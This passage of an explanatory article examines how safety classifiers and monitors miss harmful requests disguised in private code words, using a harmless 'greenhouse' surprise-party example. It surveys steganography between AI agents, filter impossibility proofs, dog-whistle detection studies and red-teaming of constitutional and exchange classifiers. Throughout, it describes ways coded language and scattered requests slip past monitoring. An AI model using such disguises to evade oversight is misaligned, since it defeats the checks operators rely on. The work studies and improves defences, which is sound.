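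They tested the measure on models they had trained to track coin flips using code words, such as "Sun" for heads. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the outside reader was a model trained without code words, and 0.29 when it had learned a smaller set of them. It was about zero when both readers were the same model, as the definition requires.

In a more informative test, the researchers forced the outside reader to reason for longer about the coded text. The gap shrank, and the reader more often worked out explicitly what the code words meant, even though no message defined them. The code had therefore stayed hidden partly because the reader hadn't reasoned for long enough. It was a simple code with two words and two meanings, and a conversation with many possible hidden topics would be harder to decode.

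The gap also depends on the task. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues garbled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. An outside reader could still use the text to solve arithmetic problems, but found it much harder to detect the model's remarks about being evaluated. A screening tool might likewise understand a conversation well enough to summarise it but miss the detail that makes it harmful.

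To use this method, an auditor needs one reader who knows the code and one who doesn't, and must be able to show both the same message and measure its effect on their answers fairly soon. An ordinary conversation with an assistant can meet these conditions because the assistant can be the informed reader. Researchers could also give one copy of a model the whole greenhouse conversation and another copy only the last message. The difference between their answers would show how much a screening tool misses when it doesn't see the turns that establish the code.

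### When the key is somewhere else

Some assistants remember earlier conversations. If Leo named the greenhouse last week and the assistant's memory contains a note about it, today's conversation may include no turns that establish the term's meaning. A classifier that sees only today's messages would then never see the term defined, like someone reading the doll letters. It would also miss the definition if Leo put it in an uploaded party plan and the classifier read only typed messages.

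Neither case contradicts the argument, because the model still got the meaning from text it received. The service gave the model that text and could also give it to the classifier, though it might have reasons not to, such as cost or privacy. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that an observer who can't see the private information behind an agent's messages may be unable to tell how much of that information the messages reveal, even if the observer knows exactly how often each message occurs.

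Public-key cryptography is an exception, because an observer can see every message and still be unable to recover the secret. Each participant keeps a private number and publishes another number computed from it. Working backwards from the published number is possible in principle, but it would take more computing power than any practical computer has. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, applied this approach to hidden messages, so Alice and Bob do not always need to share a key in advance. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026), in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, studied whether two AI agents run by different organisations could use a related method to hold a secret conversation inside an ordinary one. Leo's code lacks this protection, because anyone who reads his naming message can immediately understand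 the code.

The hardest case is a code that only the user knows, like the one Leo agreed with his cousin over the phone before asking the assistant to write a note about the greenhouse. Reading the assistant's activations would not help, because the model computes them from the transcript. If K is the private code, T the transcript and A the activations, then

I(K; A) ≤ I(K; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The activations can't reveal more about the code than the transcript does. If the note is exactly what someone would write about a real greenhouse, the transcript reveals nothing about the code, and neither do the activations.

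Real transcripts often contain hints of a hidden meaning. If Leo adds that Nora must not see the note, both the assistant and an observer have reason to suspect that it isn't about tomatoes. Such hints may justify asking a question, but not making an accusation.

A code that only the user knows is also less useful to the user. Leo can't use it to find out when the party starts, because an assistant that takes the word literally would tell him when the greenhouse opens. He must already know the secret, as he does in the note to his cousin, or ask for help that works equally well under the other meaning, such as a plan for feeding thirty people in a greenhouse, which would also work for a party. To detect that kind of use, an investigator would need evidence from outside the conversation, as in the Dickinson case.

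### What the impossibility results prove about filters

Several papers have proved that perfect filters are impossible under certain conditions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. No filter can therefore correctly judge every program a model might read or write. But the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones.

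They then proved a result for replies of limited length, which concerns a filter that sees only the model's reply. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the reply, and the filter doesn't know which code is in use.
- A forbidden reply is still forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it.

For any reply the filter allows and any reply it forbids, some reversible code turns the forbidden reply into the allowed one. Even "Tomatoes need more water" could encode the time of Nora's party. The filter therefore can't rule out that an allowed reply is a forbidden one in code, and by this reasoning it must allow every reply or block every reply.

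This proves less about everyday filtering than it may seem to, because it treats a reply as forbidden if any conceivable code, however unlikely, could make it harmful. A practical filter can let the remark about tomatoes through because almost everyone who receives it wants to know about tomatoes. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not apply to filters that consider the user's messages together with the reply, and that they did not study methods that use a model's internal representations. The proof therefore does not cover an exchange classifier that receives Leo's naming message, although such a classifier could still miss harm that a user assembles from several separate conversations.

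In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters with limited computing power. Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers in parallel. They showed that someone could build a model that finds harmful instructions hidden behind such a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in.

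If the model shares a secret key with the user, or publishes a public key, the result extends to more powerful filters, including ones that do more computation than the model. Ball and colleagues also proved that for any model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. In this proof, an imaginary judge called an oracle decides what is harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof has to keep the oracle separate because an oracle that a computer could run would itself be a filter.

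Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof are contrived. An ordinary assistant isn't built to search prompts for hidden puzzles, and decoding "greenhouse" takes almost no computation once a reader has seen the naming message. The theorems show that some models defeat these filters, but they don't show whether the models people use do, or how often a real filter misses a request like Leo's.

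The main theorem also doesn't rule out a prompt filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. That objection is fair for someone who distrusts the model altogether, but weaker for a company that trusts its assistant in most respects and would pay to run a second copy as a check. Ball and colleagues also defend contrived examples in general, because in cryptography they have sometimes come before real attacks. For instance, the weakness behind the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network had previously seemed only a theoretical curiosity.

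*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Otherwise, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. But real replies have a maximum length, so the number of forbidden texts is finite. A perfect filter then exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it.

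This is compatible with the second result of Glukhov and colleagues, which also concerns replies of limited length, because the two papers define a forbidden reply differently. Amer and colleagues use a fixed list of texts, whereas Glukhov and colleagues define it by what the recipient can decode. "See you at the greenhouse at seven" can't go on a fixed list, because it is harmless to a gardener but reveals the secret to Leo's cousin.

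A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so it does not show that filters are ineffective. They recommend that a policy state what error rate it tolerates, for what kind of use and against what kind of adversary. The adversary matters because a low average error rate in ordinary use gives little protection against someone who keeps rephrasing a request until the filter lets it through.

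## Finding coded words and working out what they stand for

Social media companies had to deal with coded words long before most people had used an AI assistant. When a site bans a word, its users often switch to an innocent-looking one, and moderators then have to find the new word. Researchers who build tools for moderators divide this work into detection, which means noticing that a word has a coded meaning, and identification, which means working out what that meaning is. A tool detects Leo's code if it marks "greenhouse" as coded, and identifies it if it links the word to Nora's party.

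A moderator usually needs both to find a coded word and to work out what it stands for. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) observed in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that people can often tell that a word is a euphemism without knowing its secret meaning. Without that meaning, they can't tell whether the message breaks a rule. Even a correct identification doesn't settle whether the message is harmful. If the word stands for a party, for example, asking about it is normally fine.

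### Hiding a word and guessing what belongs there

Zhu and colleagues built their method on BERT, an early Google language model that learned to fill in words missing from sentences. To detect euphemisms, the method needs a large collection of a community's posts and a list of target keywords, which are the plain names of things the moderators care about, such as drugs. It then works in three steps:

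1. Find the sentences that contain a target keyword, and hide the keyword.
2. Have BERT guess the missing word, and discard the sentence unless a target keyword is among its top five guesses. This removes sentences such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which almost any noun would fit.
3. Give every word in BERT's vocabulary a score, and rank the words by score.

The score of a candidate word c is

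w(c) = the sum of h(c, m) over all remaining sentences m

where h(c, m) is the probability BERT gives to c as the missing word in sentence m. An ordinary word that keeps fitting where a drug's name would go is a candidate euphemism.

To identify what a suspicious word stands for, the method collects the sentences that contain it, hides the word, and uses one classifier to discard sentences unrelated to the topic. A second classifier then picks the keyword that best fits each remaining sentence, and the result is the share of sentences assigned to each keyword. The researchers trained this second classifier on sentences in which they had hidden a keyword, so they knew the correct answers without anyone having to label the data.

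The same idea works on a small scale. This example uses the version of the greenhouse conversation in which Leo never defines his term, with the term hidden in three of his remarks. The probabilities are invented.

| Remark | "party" | "greenhouse" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ needs forty candles | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Nora must not find out about the ___ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Somebody should order a cake for the ___ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 |

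Multiplying the ratios gives 20 × 5 × 25 = 2,500, so "party" fits the three remarks together 2,500 times better than "greenhouse" does. The remark about Nora contributes least because people keep secrets about buildings too. Using several remarks also rules out some wrong answers. "Cake" would fit the remark about candles better than either word, but it doesn't make sense in the remark about ordering a cake.

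Zhu and colleagues add probabilities instead of multiplying ratios. Here, adding would give 0.55 for "party" and 0.04 for "greenhouse", a ratio of only about 14. Adding makes sense with thousands of posts, where one odd sentence shouldn't rule out a good candidate. With only three sentences, multiplying separates the candidates more clearly, but it treats the sentences as independent evidence, and remarks from a single conversation are rarely independent.

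The figure of 2,500 is also not the odds that "greenhouse" means a party. Writers often choose words to which a model gives a lower probability than some alternative, so the score needs a comparison. Suppose a family with a real greenhouse writes "The ___ needs new glass", "The tomatoes in the ___ are ripe" and "Somebody left the ___ door open". If "party" has probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001 in these sentences and "greenhouse" has 0.05, 0.20 and 0.02, the ratios are 1/50, 1/100 and 1/20. Their product is 1/100,000, which strongly favours the literal meaning.

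The comparison is harder when the family really has bought Nora a greenhouse for her birthday. She must not find out about it, and somebody may well order a cake, so the method would lean toward "party" although nobody is using a code. Anyone choosing a threshold for the score would need to test it on conversations like this one.

A tool would also have to hide every occurrence of the term at once. If "greenhouse" were still visible elsewhere in the conversation, a language model might copy it into the gap, as induction heads do, and the literal word would seem to fit better than it should.

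### What the masked-word method achieved

The original results are now mostly of historical interest because BERT is tiny by current standards. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, about 311,000 posts about weapons, and, for sexual terms, 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab. They checked the results against published lists of slang, including one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

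| Topic | Correct among top 20 candidates | Correct among top 100 | Meaning identified on first guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 45% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 45% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sexuality | 40% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

The detection figures are probably slight underestimates. The researchers checked ten apparent mistakes from the drug posts and judged only five to be real, partly because the official list left out some genuine slang. They couldn't measure recall because they couldn't tell which listed terms people had actually used in a coded sense.

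A preliminary trial on hate speech went much worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because drug slang usually refers to one specific thing, whereas people in their data used racial slurs interchangeably with ordinary swearwords. Leo's term is more like drug slang because it stands for one particular party.

The researchers also didn't know whether anyone in their data was trying to avoid moderation. People on a drug forum may use slang because those are their usual words. The researchers expected the method to withstand some deliberate evasion, since a writer who changes the surrounding words to fool it may also confuse the intended readers, but they had no data to test this.

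### Asking a language model for a glossary

A modern language model can explain a code in words, which suggests a different way to screen a conversation:

1. List the terms that the speakers seem to use in an unusual sense.
2. Write a glossary that gives the likely meaning of each term and the messages that support it.
3. Rewrite the conversation in plain words.
4. Give the rewritten conversation to a safety classifier.

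In the greenhouse conversation, the list would contain one term, defined in the glossary as "Nora's surprise party", with Leo's message introducing the term and the exchange about presents as evidence. His last question would become "What time should people get to Nora's surprise party?", which even a classifier that can't interpret codes could judge. A human reviewer could also check the glossary against the transcript.

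Nobody appears to have published a test of all four steps together, but some of them have been studied. The most relevant evidence comes from *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), which examined the in-group language of two extremist forums. Llama 3.3 defined terms from each forum, and human experts marked the definitions. On one forum, the model defined 44.7% of the terms correctly without examples of their use, and 90.3% with fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. Seeing a few uses of a term can therefore help a great deal, but the model didn't have to find the terms, because the experts had already confirmed that they were in-group language.

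*GlossoGen* (2026) applies a similar idea to codes that develop between AI agents. In its game, one agent reports a failure and another replies with a repair procedure in a compact code. A language model then interprets each message using the messages just before it and a grammar worked out for that code.

Each step can fail. The first may miss the term because Leo's last question looks ordinary. The opposite mistake is also likely, since a model told to look for hidden meanings may find them in innocent talk. When de Kock and colleagues asked models whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language, adding example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision, which is the share of flagged items that are correct.

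The glossary may give the wrong meaning for a word that was correctly listed as coded. In one example from de Kock and colleagues, Llama 3.3 translated a slang word for suicide as "forming romantic relationships". A mistake like that would remove the harmful meaning from the rewritten conversation, so the classifier could not detect it.

The rewrite must replace a word only where it is used as code. If the family is holding the party in a real greenhouse, "the greenhouse has a broken pane" should stay as it is, but "who is cleaning up after the greenhouse?" should become "who is cleaning up after the party?"

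The final classifier can also fail when the rewrite is perfect. Most people who ask when a party starts are guests, so the question looks harmless unless the classifier also receives the family's instruction to keep the details secret.

These errors compound. If the four steps succeed 80%, 90%, 95% and 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole process catches only about 62% of coded requests. Checking the glossary with the masked-word method would be a safeguard that takes little compute. If the glossary defines "greenhouse" as "party", then "party" should fit the masked uses much better than "greenhouse" does.

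### What language models know about dog whistles

Most research on how well language models decode hidden meanings has used dog whistles, expressions that mean one thing to the general public and another, often hateful, thing to a particular group. The models in these studies are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform. But the experiments are still useful for showing which kinds of help made the task easier.

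In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from the United States. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what 480 variants of these terms meant, using 12 versions of the prompt for each, and one of them read all 5,760 answers. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some included the word "secretly" as a clue.

| Prompt | Answers that gave the hidden meaning |
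|---|---|
| No definition, no clue | 8.5% |
| Clue only | 29.6% |
| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Definition and clue | 54.3% |

GPT-3 often identified a term's hidden meaning only when the prompt suggested there was one. A screening tool that only asks a model to summarise Leo's conversation might therefore detect less than one that asks directly about hidden meanings. But the test included only real dog whistles, so it doesn't show how often the same hint would lead a model to invent a hidden meaning for an innocent word.

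The model was also correct more often on terms from mainstream politics (56.0%) than on terms from the internet (29.4%). Mendelsohn and colleagues note that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that explain well-known dog whistles.

They also tested Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a text is, on 7,665 hateful sentences. The sentences scored lower when they referred to a group by a dog whistle instead of its usual name. In a similar earlier test with drug terms, Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with the average score falling only from 0.209 to 0.178. The plain sentences already had low toxicity scores, so euphemisms could not lower them much.

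In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave four models 100 sentences, half of them containing a dog whistle, and asked whether one was present, which expression it was, and what it meant. Google's Gemini did best when the prompt included some worked examples. It was right 86.7% of the time about whether a dog whistle was present, 75.5% about which expression it was, and 73.5% about its meaning. Sometimes a model correctly detected that a sentence contained a dog whistle but identified the wrong expression, one that was provocative but not coded.

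The researchers gave the same sentences to 62 online workers, who scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%, even though they could choose the terms and meanings from a list. The workers were not experts, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than members of the public.

Models did much better when the researchers supplied the hidden meaning. Each model received a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and had to pick out the coded uses. Kruk and colleagues ran the test several times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%, although discarding the inconsistent answers lowered recall. Gemini and Mixtral sometimes declined to process the material because it was offensive. Similar refusals could prevent a model from producing a glossary or a rewrite just when the hidden meaning is harmful.

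Kruk and colleagues then used GPT-4 to pick out 16,550 coded uses from Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress. When they checked 400 by hand, 85.3% were correct. Counting cases where the speaker had used the term as a dog whistle with a different hidden meaning raised the figure to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from people who used the term in its coded sense without meaning to attack anyone, such as to criticise the attitude behind it. Private vocabulary would raise the same difficulty. For example, a cousin who asks why everyone keeps calling the party "the greenhouse" is using the code without trying to find out a secret.

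These tests used terms that the researchers already knew. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) studied the harder problem of finding new ones. They gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how well it found the rest. Their method, EarShot, looks for posts that resemble those containing known dog whistles. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those posts, or filters the posts and extracts keywords. They also tested Word2Vec, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

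The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, with more weight on precision. Each is the best result from several versions of the method.

| Posts | Masked-word method | Word2Vec | EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, with a dog whistle in every post | 1.1 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Gab, about 300,000 posts | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitter, 7 million posts | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The masked-word method easily beat Word2Vec in the tests by Zhu and colleagues but did worse than Word2Vec in those by Sasse and colleagues. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the method handling only single tokens, since many dog whistles are phrases. They also used ready-made models of social media language, whereas Zhu and colleagues adapted BERT to each collection of posts.

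Precision was the main problem for EarShot. On the Twitter posts, one version found 60% of the dog whistles it was looking for, but fewer than 1% of the terms it listed were correct. Its true precision may be somewhat higher, because a genuine dog whistle counted as an error if it wasn't in the glossary. The hardest terms to find were emoji, recent inventions and phrases with a common literal use, such as "Federal Reserve". Leo's "greenhouse" belongs to the last two groups.

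### Which disguises are hardest to spot

More recent models do better but still miss a good deal. Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and two other models on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, of which 44.8% contained coded language. Some prompts included the researchers' taxonomy of eleven ways to disguise meaning.

With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's accuracy in deciding whether a post contained coded language rose from 78.5% to 84.3%. Its span recall, the share of individual coded expressions it found, rose from 48.3% to 62.3%. It also wrongly flagged more of the posts without coded language, 10.0% compared with 6.7%. The other two models improved less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose only from 82.2% to 83.2%.

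The researchers tried four older taxonomies of disguises with GPT-5.4, and two of them made it less accurate than it was with no taxonomy. The researchers suggest this happens when a taxonomy covers too few of the disguises people use.

The table shows how GPT-5.4 performed on each class with the new taxonomy. The examples are harmless ones for Nora's party.

| Class | Example | Posts flagged | Expressions found |
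|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | "p@rty" | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Phonetic substitution | "par tea" | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Formal compression | "SP" for "surprise party" | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| Formal encoding system | "cnegl" | 95.2% | 44.9% |
| Conventional sign reassignment | "greenhouse", if a community adopted it | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | "surparty" | 82.1% | 52.9% |
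| Referential alias | "the birthday girl" for Nora | 100% | 90.6% |
| Semantic circumlocution | "the thing on Saturday" | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Metaphor and metonymy | "the cake" for the party | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | a balloon emoji | 93.1% | 57.1% |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | "fiesta" | 80.0% | 30.8% |

The model was least likely to flag posts that used an existing word with a new meaning as a disguise, which is the class closest to Leo's. It missed 43.8% of these posts without the taxonomy and 28.9% with it.

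The ranking changes for individual expressions. GPT-5.4 found the smallest share in the cross-linguistic class, but that figure is based on only 13 examples. Among the larger classes, ciphers and similar encodings were hardest. The model flagged almost every post that contained one but found fewer than half of the encoded expressions, possibly because something else in the post prompted the flag. For a glossary, finding the expression matters more than flagging the post, because the model can't define a term it hasn't found.

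Some private terms belong to more than one class. If "greenhouse" gradually drifted from naming the venue to meaning the party, it would also be a metonym, a kind of disguise that GPT-5.4 detected more often. Firoozfar and colleagues caution that these comparisons may favour their taxonomy because they designed the classes themselves.

Results also depend heavily on the language and setting. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested models on coded language in Chinese restaurant and business reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, but at the expense of precision, which was highest for a small Qwen model. When Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 800 of these reviews, it flagged only 17.1% of the coded ones without a taxonomy and 41.6% with theirs. High scores on English social media posts may therefore not carry over to other kinds of text, including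 conversations with an assistant.

### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

Algospeak is language that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to a wide audience. The more they alter it, the harder it becomes for anyone to follow. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*.

Researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each one in seven ways, at five levels of intensity, to make 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. When the disguise was code words, the models lost the ability to reconstruct the original before they lost the ability to detect the misinformation. Reconstruction fell below half after about 0.5 to 1.2 substitutions, depending on the model,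 and detection fell below half after about 1.7 to 3.7.

GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers analysed in most detail, reconstructed the original correctly in only 40% of cases with one unknown code word. It missed half the misinformation at 2.7 code words according to the paper's main analysis, but at 3.7 according to a later table, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

No people took part in the study, so the researchers used a model's ability to reconstruct a word as a proxy for human understanding. A reconstruction counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original wording, so a person who wrote "celebration" instead of "party" would have failed despite understanding the message. This strict threshold may partly explain why understanding seemed to fall so early. GPT-4o also chose which words the researchers replaced. A sentence with several code words may no longer contain a recognisable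 false claim for a detector to judge.

The trade-off is still a useful way to think about private vocabulary. If U is the chance that the intended reader understands a message and D is the chance that a detector flags it, Fillies and colleagues describe the evader as trying to maximise

U × (1 − D)

Suppose a classifier reads only Leo's last question and has a 2% chance of flagging it. A stranger who sees only that question might have a 5% chance of guessing what he means, so the chance that the question is both understood and not flagged is 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.05. An assistant that has read his definition might have a 98% chance of understanding him, which raises the result to about 0.96. Because Leo explained the code first, his obscure wording does little to stop the assistant from understanding him. If the classifier also reads the definition and its chance of flagging the question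 rises to 90%, the result falls to about 0.10.

Fillies and colleagues expected something like this, because in their theory, people with more shared background can understand heavier disguises. But their experiment gave the readers no definitions, so it didn't measure how much a private explanation helps.

### From a community's slang to a single conversation

Many of these methods need a large amount of text from one community. Zhu and colleagues could combine evidence from thousands of sentences, and EarShot needs other posts to search, but Leo may use his term only three times. A general language model can indicate what is normal in English, but not what is normal for this family.

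A model may also recognise a dog whistle because it read about it in training, which can't happen with Leo's term. A model's scores on well-known codes could therefore overstate how well it would do on private ones, especially where the transcript contains few clues.

A conversation may contain an explanation that a social media post lacks. If Leo states his definition, a model that reads it is roughly in the position of GPT-4 in the easier test by Kruk and colleagues, where the prompt supplied the hidden meaning. It mainly has to decide which uses are coded. If the meaning emerges only from remarks about candles and cake, the task is closer to the one in which de Kock and colleagues provided example posts, but with fewer examples and no confirmation that the word is a code. If the turns that establish the meaning are missing, all of these methods have little evidence to use.

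Researchers could measure how much each kind of evidence contributes by removing one kind at a time. Starting with a full conversation, they could delete the definition, then the remarks that hint at a party, and record when the glossary stops giving the right meaning. They could also test the same method on conversations about real greenhouses, including one that a family is keeping secret as a present, to measure how often it finds a code where there is none.

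Such a study should also compare the glossary with simpler approaches. A model that can infer the meaning of "greenhouse" from the transcript might not need to write that meaning down, and a classifier trained on whole conversations could judge each one in a single step. The glossary would still let a reviewer see why a conversation was suspicious, but it would take more computation and add steps where errors could occur.

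## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A classifier that reads the whole conversation doesn't need a glossary if it works out the private meanings itself. Many safety classifiers read only one message or one reply. In some conversations, no classifier with this limit can reliably detect harmful intent.

### Two conversations with the same last message

Suppose Leo's cousin Priya uses the same family assistant to organise a day of repotting tomatoes in the family's greenhouse. Her plans are listed openly in the calendar. Her conversation and Leo's end with the same question.

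| Earlier messages | Last message | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leo says he will call Nora's surprise party "the greenhouse" | "What time should people get to the greenhouse?" | Flag |
| Priya says she needs helpers to repot tomatoes | "What time should people get to the greenhouse?" | Allow |

A classifier that sees only the last message receives identical text in both conversations, so it must give them the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier wrongly flags Priya, and if it is below, the classifier wrongly allows Leo's request.

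Deciding at random doesn't help. If the classifier flags this message with probability p, it is right about Leo with probability p and right about Priya with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

A classifier that sees only the last message can't distinguish a harmful conversation from a benign one that ends with the same message. If it flags a fraction p of the messages in such pairs, its recall and false-positive rate on them are both p, so changing the threshold moves them together. If these pairs make up a share q of a test, the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 1 − q/2, which is 90% when q is 20%.

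The two kinds of conversation are not equally common in real traffic. If 999 of every 1,000 people who send this question are gardeners, a classifier that always allows it is right 99.9% of the time, but its recall is zero. High accuracy on ordinary traffic is therefore poor evidence that a classifier can handle private vocabulary.

Adding the assistant's reply may not help either. If the party and the repotting both start at seven, the assistant may answer "Seven o'clock" in both conversations, and a classifier that reads only the last question and answer would again score 50%. The classifier also needs the family's instruction to keep the party secret, because without it Leo's question would be harmless.

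### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two designs that differ in how much of the conversation a classifier reads when it judges a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to restrict. They then trained two classifiers on example requests and replies that a language model generated from these rules. The input classifier read the model's input. The output classifier read only the model's reply and updated its score with every token, so it could stop a harmful reply partway through.

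In a sample of red-teaming prompts (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard), about 14% succeeded against a model that had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

But neither classifier read the user's messages and the reply together. In the greenhouse conversation, the input classifier would have Leo's definition but not the reply. If it allowed his question, the output classifier would receive only "Seven o'clock, and use the side gate" and could not detect that this gave away a secret.

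*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past this design. In one, the user scatters the parts of a request through a longer text, and the model puts them back together. In the other, the model disguises its reply, sometimes so that a reader can't interpret it without the user's messages. A reply in private vocabulary belongs to the second class.

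The remedy was a single exchange classifier that scores both the user's prompt and the model's reply. It scores the prompt before the model writes anything, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, reading each batch together with the conversation that led to it. It can therefore connect an odd word in the reply with the message that gave the word its meaning. A request split into scattered pieces also becomes easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a recognisable way when it answers. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

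Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier the replies as well, and found that it worked without a special training method.

### How much the red-teaming shows

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table includes two later systems that also use exchange classifiers.

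| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rate fell by about half with the single exchange classifier, but 13 and 2 are small numbers. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have led to 13 × 226/695, or about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding two or fewer:

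e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

A result at least this good would therefore occur about 21% of the time even if the new design were no better than the old one. The calculation also treats the old rate as known, when it is an estimate from only 13 cases. Another test uses all 15 vulnerabilities. The second trial had 24.5% of the queries, so two or fewer of the vulnerabilities would fall in it by chance about 25% of the time.

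Red-teamers also reported needing more time to break the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The difference is large, but the exchange classifier's figure comes from a single attack.

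The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Under the second test, a share this small would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer systems are harder to defeat, but weaker evidence of why, because the last two systems used newer classifier models and the researchers had by then replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards.

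The first comparison is also confounded. The old classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, was a larger model than the old output classifier. The new design therefore evaluated replies with a more capable model as well as more context. To separate the two effects, researchers could test the larger model on the replies alone.

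The red-teamers could also use any method, and the results don't separate out attacks that relied on private vocabulary, so the vulnerability rate could have halved without any improvement on requests like Leo's. The argument about identical last messages doesn't depend on these counts and is the better reason to use an exchange classifier for private vocabulary.

### Paying for the extra reading

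The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the original pair, because a larger model now had to read every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with two-stage screening. A small exchange classifier reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of the total, to a larger one that makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone, so the threshold there can be low.

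The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the large one. It accounts for about 77% of the system's compute because it reads every conversation, while the large one reads only a tenth of them. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The production version saves more compute by replacing the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations.

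Two-stage screening is weak against private vocabulary. A request reaches the large classifier only if the small one flags it, and small models are more likely to miss a code. Suppose the small classifier flags 70% of coded requests and the large one catches 90% of those. Together they catch 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, though the large one alone might have caught 90% of all coded requests. The researchers chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of their red-teaming examples, but that helps only if those examples include codes like Leo's.

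Expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the target questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What a disguise costs the person using it

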